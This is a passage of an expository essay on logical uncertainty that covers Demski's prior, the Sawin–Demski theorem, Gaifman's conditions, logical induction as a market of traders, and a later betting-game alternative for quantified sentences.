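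No program can carry out step 2 exactly, because no program can tell in general whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski gives a program that searches for a contradiction for a limited time and keeps the sentence if it finds none. If it finds a contradiction later, it removes the most recent sentence. Each run continues until φ or ¬φ appears. The program then records which one appeared, raises the time limit and starts again. Every contradiction has a proof of some finite length, so undetected contradictions become rarer as the limit rises, and the share of runs that end with φ tends to P(φ). A program can also calculate these chances directly instead of sampling, so the prior is limit computable.

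It also satisfies the strong Cournot condition, since any sentence consistent with the axioms might be drawn first. It therefore violates the Gaifman condition, because "PA is inconsistent" has a positive chance of being drawn first, so Con(PA) has probability below 1 even though each of its instances has probability 1.

The failure also affects learning about ordinary predicates. In a language with names 0, S0, SS0, … and a predicate B, but no induction axiom for B, the process might begin with the sentence "0 is B, the successor of anything that is B is B, and something is not B". This sentence is consistent and implies every named instance of B. Checking instances therefore never rules out the theories that contain it, and the probability of "everything is B" stays below a fixed number less than 1.

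Later variants change what the process samples or how it checks consistency. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* presents a version by Demski, Benja Fallenstein and a co-author that samples Turing machines, which are idealised computer programs, instead of sentences. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a version by Sam Eisenstat that requires only propositional consistency, meaning that no contradiction follows from the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone. A program can check this for any finite set of sentences.

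### Nine out of ten

A different objection to Demski's prior concerns statistical patterns. It came up at a December 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn 2013) lists what the participants wanted from a prior. A program should be able to compute the prior and update it quickly. The prior should approach a coherent limit as the reasoner considers more sentences, and it should give every sentence of length ℓ a probability of at least 2^−ℓ unless coherence forces the probability to be 0. Finally, if 90% of a long list of sentences are true and there is no other relevant information about them, each should have a probability of about 0.9.

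Hahn judges Demski's prior the closest to satisfactory of the existing proposals, but it fails the last demand, as the workshop participant Paul Christiano pointed out. Suppose no axiom says anything about F, and the reasoner learns that exactly 90% of the sentences F(1), F(2), …, F(10¹⁰⁰) are true. When the process reaches one of these sentences early on, the sentence and its negation are both consistent with the 90% figure and about equally likely to be drawn, so the process makes the sentence true with probability of about 1/2. After it has settled about 2 × 10⁹⁹ sentences this way, about half of them are false. That reaches the limit of 10⁹⁹ false sentences, so all the remaining ones must be true.

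If the process took the sentences in a random order, this would give the right answer. A fifth of them would be true with probability 1/2 and the rest with probability 1, for an average of 0.9. But the process tends to take short sentences first, so F(1) gets a probability of about 0.5, and so does F(c) if c is an enormous number with a short description. The prior thus treats easily described cases as likely exceptions to the pattern, even when their descriptions have nothing to do with F.

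Hahn describes a process that starts from the 90% statement, whereas conditioning on that statement means discarding the runs in which it turns out false. The process is far more likely to draw the 90% statement itself, in which case it behaves as Hahn describes, than to reach 90% by settling all 10¹⁰⁰ sentences with independent fair coins. Surviving runs of the second kind would give each sentence a probability of 0.9, but the chance that so many fair coins would come out 90% true is less than one in 10 to the power 10⁹⁹. Some other surviving runs contain a short rule that produces the same percentage, such as "F fails exactly at the multiples of ten", so the figure of 0.5 is rough. Still, nothing in the prior raises the probability of the easily described cases to 0.9.

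The participants discussed several repairs. One was to learn that a sentence F(i), drawn at random with shorter sentences more likely, is true with probability 90%. The language would need new symbols to express this, and Hahn reports that no proposal was complete.

### The Sawin–Demski theorem

Hutter's prior learns universal statements, but no program can approach it. Demski's prior is limit computable, meaning that a program can approach it, but it does not fully learn universal statements. A compromise would be to require certainty only about the simplest universal truths, the true Π1 sentences. A Π1 sentence states that every number passes some computable test, so a computer can check its instances one at a time. The question is whether a limit computable prior can give probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence.

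At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Demski proposed modifying his prior along such lines, and Will Sawin, a mathematician then at Princeton, showed that this has a bad consequence. Suppose a program produces guesses P₀(φ), P₁(φ), P₂(φ), … that converge to P(φ) for every sentence φ. If P is coherent with PA as the background theory and gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1, then it gives some true Π2 sentence probability 0.

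A short proof uses Gödel's method of self-reference to construct a sentence φ equivalent to "for every k ≥ 1 there is a stage t after k at which the guess Pₜ(φ) is below 1/k". This sentence is Π2 because a computer can calculate each guess.

1. Suppose φ is false. Then for some number k, the guess for φ is at least 1/k at every stage after k. The sentence that states this for that particular k is a true Π1 sentence, so it has probability 1.
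2. That sentence contradicts φ, so coherence gives P(φ) = 0.
3. But guesses that are always at least 1/k after stage k cannot converge to 0. This is a contradiction, so φ is true.
4. Since φ is true, the guesses fall below 1/k at some stage after k, for every k. They converge, so their limit P(φ) must be 0.

For each k, the corresponding instance of φ states that the guess is below 1/k at some stage after k. Such a stage exists, and PA can prove this by computing the guess at that stage. Every finite conjunction of instances therefore has probability 1, while φ has probability 0, so the Gaifman condition fails by the largest possible amount.

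The proof agrees with MIRI's *New report*, which announced the release of Sawin and Demski's paper in December 2014. The abstract refers to "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities" for some short true Π2 statements. By the same argument, a version of φ with a fixed threshold, such as 1/100 in place of 1/k, is true and has a probability of at most 1/100. This version only has to specify the program and the threshold, so it is short if they are.

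One can use a trick due to the logician J. Barkley Rosser to prove the stronger result that no coherent, limit computable P gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1. Let ρ be a sentence about the guesses for ρ itself. Call a stage low if every later guess is at most 2/3, and high if every later guess is at least 1/3. Let ρ say that some low stage has no high stage before it. The guesses converge, so there is a low stage or a high stage.

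Suppose some low stage s has no high stage before it. "Stage s is low" is a true Π1 sentence, so it has probability 1. PA proves that none of the finitely many earlier stages is high, because each is followed by a guess below 1/3. Together these facts imply ρ, so P(ρ) = 1, which is impossible because the guesses never exceed 2/3 after stage s. In the remaining case, some high stage s comes before every low stage. By the same reasoning, "stage s is high" has probability 1 and PA proves that no stage up to s is low. Together these facts refute ρ, so P(ρ) = 0, which is also impossible because the guesses never fall below 1/3 after stage s.

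A program can therefore become certain of every true Π1 sentence and coherent in the long run only if its guesses for some other sentences never settle. The first argument still applies to such a program, so φ is true and the program's guesses for φ fall below every positive number again and again.

### Demski's verdict and Hutter's reply

In *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, Laurent (2013) had opened a mailing-list discussion of Hutter's work a few days before the result. On 16 July Demski wrote in the discussion that the workshop had decided the Gaifman condition was "probably a bad idea". The full condition forces certainty about all of arithmetic, so it seemed useless to him for representing uncertainty about mathematics. Sawin had now shown that even much weaker versions cause trouble.

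Hutter replied the next day that he meant his prior to model induction, not uncertainty about true but unprovable sentences. Someone unsure whether 1 + 1 = 2 can treat the Peano axioms as universal hypotheses and individual sums and products as data, and the probability of the axioms will then tend to 1. Hutter regarded the prior as a gold standard to approximate, like Solomonoff's method for sequences, though he granted that his prior is much further from computable. He thought any approximation had to preserve the Gaifman condition at least for "hypotheses of practical interest", and he knew of no other method that handled those hypotheses correctly.

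The two positions are compatible. If the prior is certain of Con(PA), a scientist who takes arithmetic for granted and wants to learn about ravens loses only the ability to compute the prior. But for a reasoner who is uncertain about arithmetic itself, the prior was supposed to represent that uncertainty, and being certain of Con(PA) removes it.

In August Demski added, in Laurent's thread, that he and others had passed around a draft of Sawin's result but were unsure whether it was new. The obvious place to look for an earlier proof was the 1982 paper by Gaifman and Snir. Their theorems cannot include Sawin's result as a special case, because their probabilities give every arithmetical truth probability 1, including every true Π2 sentence. Their closest result is a trade-off between dogmatism and complexity, which implies that every prior with limit computable values on elementary sentences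 gives probability 0 to some Π2 sentence that is true in some world. That sentence concerns empirical facts such as coin tosses, whereas the sentence in Sawin and Demski's result is a truth of arithmetic.

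## Gaifman's conditions as requirements on reasoners with limited computation

The Gaifman condition makes a reasoner certain of every arithmetical truth. Coherence alone is weaker, but it still requires certainty about every theorem, however long the proof. For example, if the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, then PA has a proof of this that follows the computation of the digit, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. The same holds for the output of every program that halts. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and *Logical Induction* traces it back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

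The standard argument for coherence makes the problem worse, because it treats ignorance of mathematics as a fault along with inconsistency. A bookmaker can offer an incoherent bettor a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together lose the bettor money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has computed the digit of π can do the same to anyone who has not.

### Coherence within limited resources

Gaifman's 2004 paper *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* keeps the rules of coherence but makes them relative to what a reasoner with limited deductive resources can establish. Two sentences must have equal probabilities if the reasoner can prove them equivalent within those resources, but they need not if the proof would take more. A statement such as "n is prime", for a particular n, can then have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, even though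 PA proves or refutes it.

Near 10¹⁰⁰, for instance, about one number in 230 is prime, and someone who knows only the size of n can reasonably give "n is prime" that probability. Checking that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide n takes very little computation and raises the probability to about 1 in 61, because 11 numbers in 15 are divisible by at least one of them. A complete test would move it to 0 or 1. The probability changes because the reasoner has done more deduction, without observing anything new.

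Paul Christiano also relaxed coherence in his 2014 report, *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*. According to MIRI's summary, he proposed a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to first-order sentences and updates them on observations. The main difficulty was to loosen logical consistency enough for a reasoner with limited computation without losing useful inferences or correct updating. He also treated mathematical theories as hidden structure that constrains physical observations.

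*Logical Induction* groups Christiano's proposal with an older one by the philosopher Ian Hacking. Both require P(A) ≤ P(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. They leave open what the probabilities should be when the reasoner suspects a connection but has no proof.

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out the general problem in a 2015 report, *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty*. In MIRI's summary, a logically uncertain reasoner can know a programming language and a program without knowing what the program outputs. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of such reasoning to help build reliable artificial reasoners. In comments that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published, MIRI called probabilities on logical sentences the simplest formal setting for studying reasoners with limited powers of deduction.

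### Coherence as a destination

A reasoner that cannot be coherent now might still become coherent eventually. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) treats coherent probabilities as what a reasoner would reach after thinking forever. A program M produces successive estimates M₁(φ), M₂(φ), … for each sentence φ, and the limits of these estimates should be coherent. Demski's prior already allows this.

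But coherence in the limit puts no constraint on the estimates at any particular stage. Suppose a program outputs a single number. A reasoner could assign probability 1 to both "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" until it had run the program, correct itself afterwards, and still be coherent in the limit. Its estimates would be useless for any program too slow to run.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the estimates to reflect logical patterns early. They call a sequence of sentences quickly computable if a program can write down the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. *Inductive coherence* requires the following for all quickly computable sequences:

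- The estimate for a fixed contradiction tends to 0.
- If each φₙ provably implies φₙ₊₁, then Mₙ(φₙ) converges.
- If, for every n, exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is provably true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) tends to 1.

The proofs may be far longer than any the program could find by stage n. If the φₙ are theorems that are easy to write down but hard to prove, putting a contradiction in each of the other two places of the last rule shows that Mₙ(φₙ) tends to 1. The rules also make the limits coherent. Sequences that repeat a single sentence forever are quickly computable, so the rules apply to them and give convergence, probability 1 for theorems, and additivity.

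A variant of Demski's prior that samples programs instead of sentences satisfies all three rules, but it is not guaranteed to learn frequencies. If the digits of π are hard to predict, a sensible probability for "the nth digit is a 7" is 10% until someone computes the digit, and inductive coherence does not guarantee this estimate. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* separates the task of respecting logical relations from the task of learning from how often similar claims are true. In early 2016 MIRI's researchers had methods for each task but did not know how to combine them.

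None of these rules mentions quantifiers. Adding one that did could not make the reasoner certain of every true Π1 sentence, because the stronger form of the Sawin–Demski theorem shows that no program whose estimates have a coherent limit can have that certainty.

### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

*Logical Induction* lists seventeen properties that people have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty, and credits two of them, coherence in the limit and Gaifman inductivity, to Gaifman's 1964 paper. Gaifman inductivity requires belief in a true Π1 sentence to approach certainty as the reasoner sees more of its instances. PA proves every instance of a true Π1 sentence, so a reasoner that keeps collecting PA's theorems eventually sees each one. Inductivity therefore requires its probability for every true Π1 sentence to approach 1.

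(Crediting inductivity to the 1964 paper is a little loose, since the condition there concerns a single fixed assignment of probabilities.)

A logical inductor's probabilities become coherent in the limit but do not satisfy inductivity. They are prices in an imaginary market, where a share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A price of 75 cents on day n means the reasoner gives φ probability 0.75 that day. A slow deductive process outputs theorems over time. By day n, for example, it might have output every theorem with a PA proof of at most n characters.

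A trader is a rule that determines, from the prices so far, which shares to buy and sell each day. It is efficient if a program can produce its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. A plausible world is an assignment of truth values to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader's holdings have a value in each plausible world. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible at the time, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit.

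Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem is published, the trader can lose only the finite sum it has spent. Afterwards it gains 50 cents every day. Traders can also profit from sentences that deduction never settles. Say PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. The shares cost $5 in total, and once "φ or ψ" is published, they are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

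The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market, meaning that none can make unlimited money from a bounded risk. This suitably weakens the Dutch book argument, because a reasoner can meet the criterion and still lose a bet to a bookmaker who happens to know one distant digit of π.

Prices that meet the criterion exist, and a program can compute them. Finding them is difficult because traders react to prices and prices depend on trades. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other price, no price would balance the market. Trades must therefore change continuously with the price, so that somewhere between a price at which traders buy and one at which they sell, they do neither. The program combines more and more traders into one, and each day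 it searches for prices at which this combined trader has almost nothing to gain.

### Why the limit is coherent

The price of each sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever while holding at most one share at a time.

The limiting prices, written P∞, obey the coherence rules for similar reasons. If the price of a theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait until the theorem was published and then make 10 cents a day. If φ and ψ are incompatible and the price of "φ or ψ" settled at something other than the sum of their prices, a trader could buy whichever side was cheaper and sell the other, and the holdings would cancel out in every plausible world. The actual proofs replace these abrupt strategies with continuous ones.

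The criterion also combines the two tasks that MIRI had separated. For any quickly computable sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, even if deduction takes far longer to reach it. If 10% of the sentences in a sequence of decidable sentences are true, and no efficient strategy can select a subsequence with a different frequency, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 10 cents. Demski's prior failed a similar requirement in the example of a list that is 90% true.

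### Why the limit breaks the Gaifman condition

Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input n but takes longer and longer as n grows, and PA cannot prove the general statement that its output is always one of these. PA can still prove each instance by running the program. A logical inductor learns the pattern and, for all large enough n, assigns the nth instance a probability close to 1 by day n. But its limiting probability for the general statement stays below 1. *Logical Induction* proves that logical inductors are non-dogmatic, meaning that the limiting probability P∞(φ) is below 1 for every sentence φ that PA does not prove and above 0 for every φ that PA does not refute.

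The proof uses a trader with one dollar. The trader spends 50 cents on a share of φ when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when the price falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price tended to 0, the trader would buy unlimited shares for at most a dollar in total. As long as PA does not refute φ, some plausible world always makes φ true and every share worth $1, so the trader's possible profit would have no limit. The criterion forbids this, so the price cannot tend to 0.

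As with Demski's prior, "PA is inconsistent" therefore keeps a positive probability in the limit, and the Gaifman condition fails for Con(PA). It also fails for every other Π1 sentence that is true but unprovable in PA. There is even a minimum size for the gap between the two sides of the condition:

P∞(∀x F(x)) ≤ 1 − C·2^(−κ), while P∞(F(0) ∧ … ∧ F(n)) = 1 for every n.

Here κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence ¬∀x F(x), and C is a positive constant. The bound guarantees more doubt for shorter sentences but sets no upper limit on the doubt, and the theory does not require the limiting price of Con(PA) to be high. There is no gap for the other Π1 sentences. Both sides are 1 if PA proves the sentence, and both are eventually 0 if the sentence is false, because PA then refutes one of its instances.

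### Not waiting for a program to halt

A logical inductor instead learns bounded versions of these statements. Suppose a program q never halts, but PA cannot prove this. By non-dogmatism, the limiting probability of "q halts" is positive. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability assigned on day n to "q halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0 as n increases.

These results are consistent because some models of PA contain elements that no numeral names. For each particular number k, PA proves that q does not halt within k steps, so P∞ assigns probability 0 to q halting within k steps. All the probability that P∞ assigns to "q halts" therefore lies on complete theories in which q halts after a number of steps that no numeral names. By the theorem about f, the reasoner also stops expecting q to halt within f(n) steps by day n, when deduction may still be far from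 checking that many steps.

Similarly, the probability assigned on day n that no PA proof of f(n) or fewer symbols ends in a contradiction tends to 1. The same holds for any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including theories much stronger than PA.

These theorems would be unimpressive alone, as *Logical Induction* acknowledges, because a reasoner could satisfy them by trusting every theory until someone found a contradiction. A logical inductor also learns to recognise inconsistent theories early. Given a quickly computable sequence of such theories, its probability on day n that the nth theory is inconsistent tends to 1, even if the shortest contradictions are enormously long. Similarly, given a quickly computable sequence of programs that halt, its probability on day n that the nth program halts tends to 1, even if the programs take enormously long to do so.

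### Is the loss acceptable?

The case for accepting that logical induction remains uncertain about some true Π1 sentences begins with the Sawin–Demski theorem. It shows that every program whose probabilities converge to a coherent limit has this limitation, so no rival with those properties could avoid it.

Openness to unproved sentences also lets a reasoner add axioms by conditioning. Conditioning a logical inductor for PA on an extra sentence consistent with PA gives a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. A reasoner can even start with no mathematical axioms and condition on the axioms of PA one after another. This works because the limiting probabilities of longer and longer conjunctions of the axioms stay above some positive number. These probabilities would tend to 0 if each new axiom were an independent coin toss. *Logical Induction* adds that deduction never gives the reasoner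 evidence against unnamed numbers.

However, most people who ask whether a program halts mean after an ordinary finite number of steps, so the probability that a never-halting program halts should eventually go to 0. A logical inductor permanently gives some of these programs a positive probability of halting, and the value of being open to different axioms does not justify this doubt. The substitute is also weaker in practice than it sounds, because the theorems give no computable bound on how long the reasoner takes to learn, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use.

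Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that logical induction ignores the structure of first-order sentences and does not relate F(x) to "something is F". The objection is partly right, since a logical inductor starts by treating a quantified sentence as an unanalysed unit. But the published theorems include "if F(3), then something is F", so in the limit "something is F" is at least as probable as any finite disjunction of its instances, and only the Gaifman condition is missing.

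They also object that a logical inductor takes its theory as given and does not explain why anyone should trust PA. Starting without axioms and conditioning on PA only postpones this question, because someone still has to choose PA.

### Betting on quantified sentences

In their alternative, a game determines what each share pays. A share in "something is F" lets its holder exchange it for a finite disjunction of instances that the holder chooses. The holder of a share in "everything is F" must exchange it for a finite conjunction of instances that an opponent chooses. The players remove one quantifier at a time until they reach a statement that a computer can check, and the share then pays $1 or nothing.

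The game is needed because checking larger and larger finite ranges gives wrong answers. "There is a number x that is at least as large as every number y" is false, but it is true whenever x and y are both limited to the numbers from 0 to t.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that prices in their market converge, and that the price of a sentence tends to 1 if some program can always win playing the sentence's side. This is trivial for a true Π1 sentence, because whichever instances the opponent picks are true, so the share pays. The price of every true Π1 sentence, including Con(PA), therefore tends to 1.

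These prices are computable, so by the stronger Sawin–Demski theorem their limits cannot be coherent with PA as the background theory. The market gives up coherence to become certain of true Π1 sentences, whereas logical induction gives up that certainty to keep coherence. As its designers point out, the market does not satisfy the full Gaifman condition either, because its prices would then converge to the truth value of every arithmetical sentence.

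Their guarantee can fail even for theorems. PA proves that for every program x there is a number y such that x either halts within y steps or never halts. But a program that could always choose a suitable y could solve the halting problem, so no program can play this side and always win. The price of the sentence converges, but their theorem does not determine the limit.
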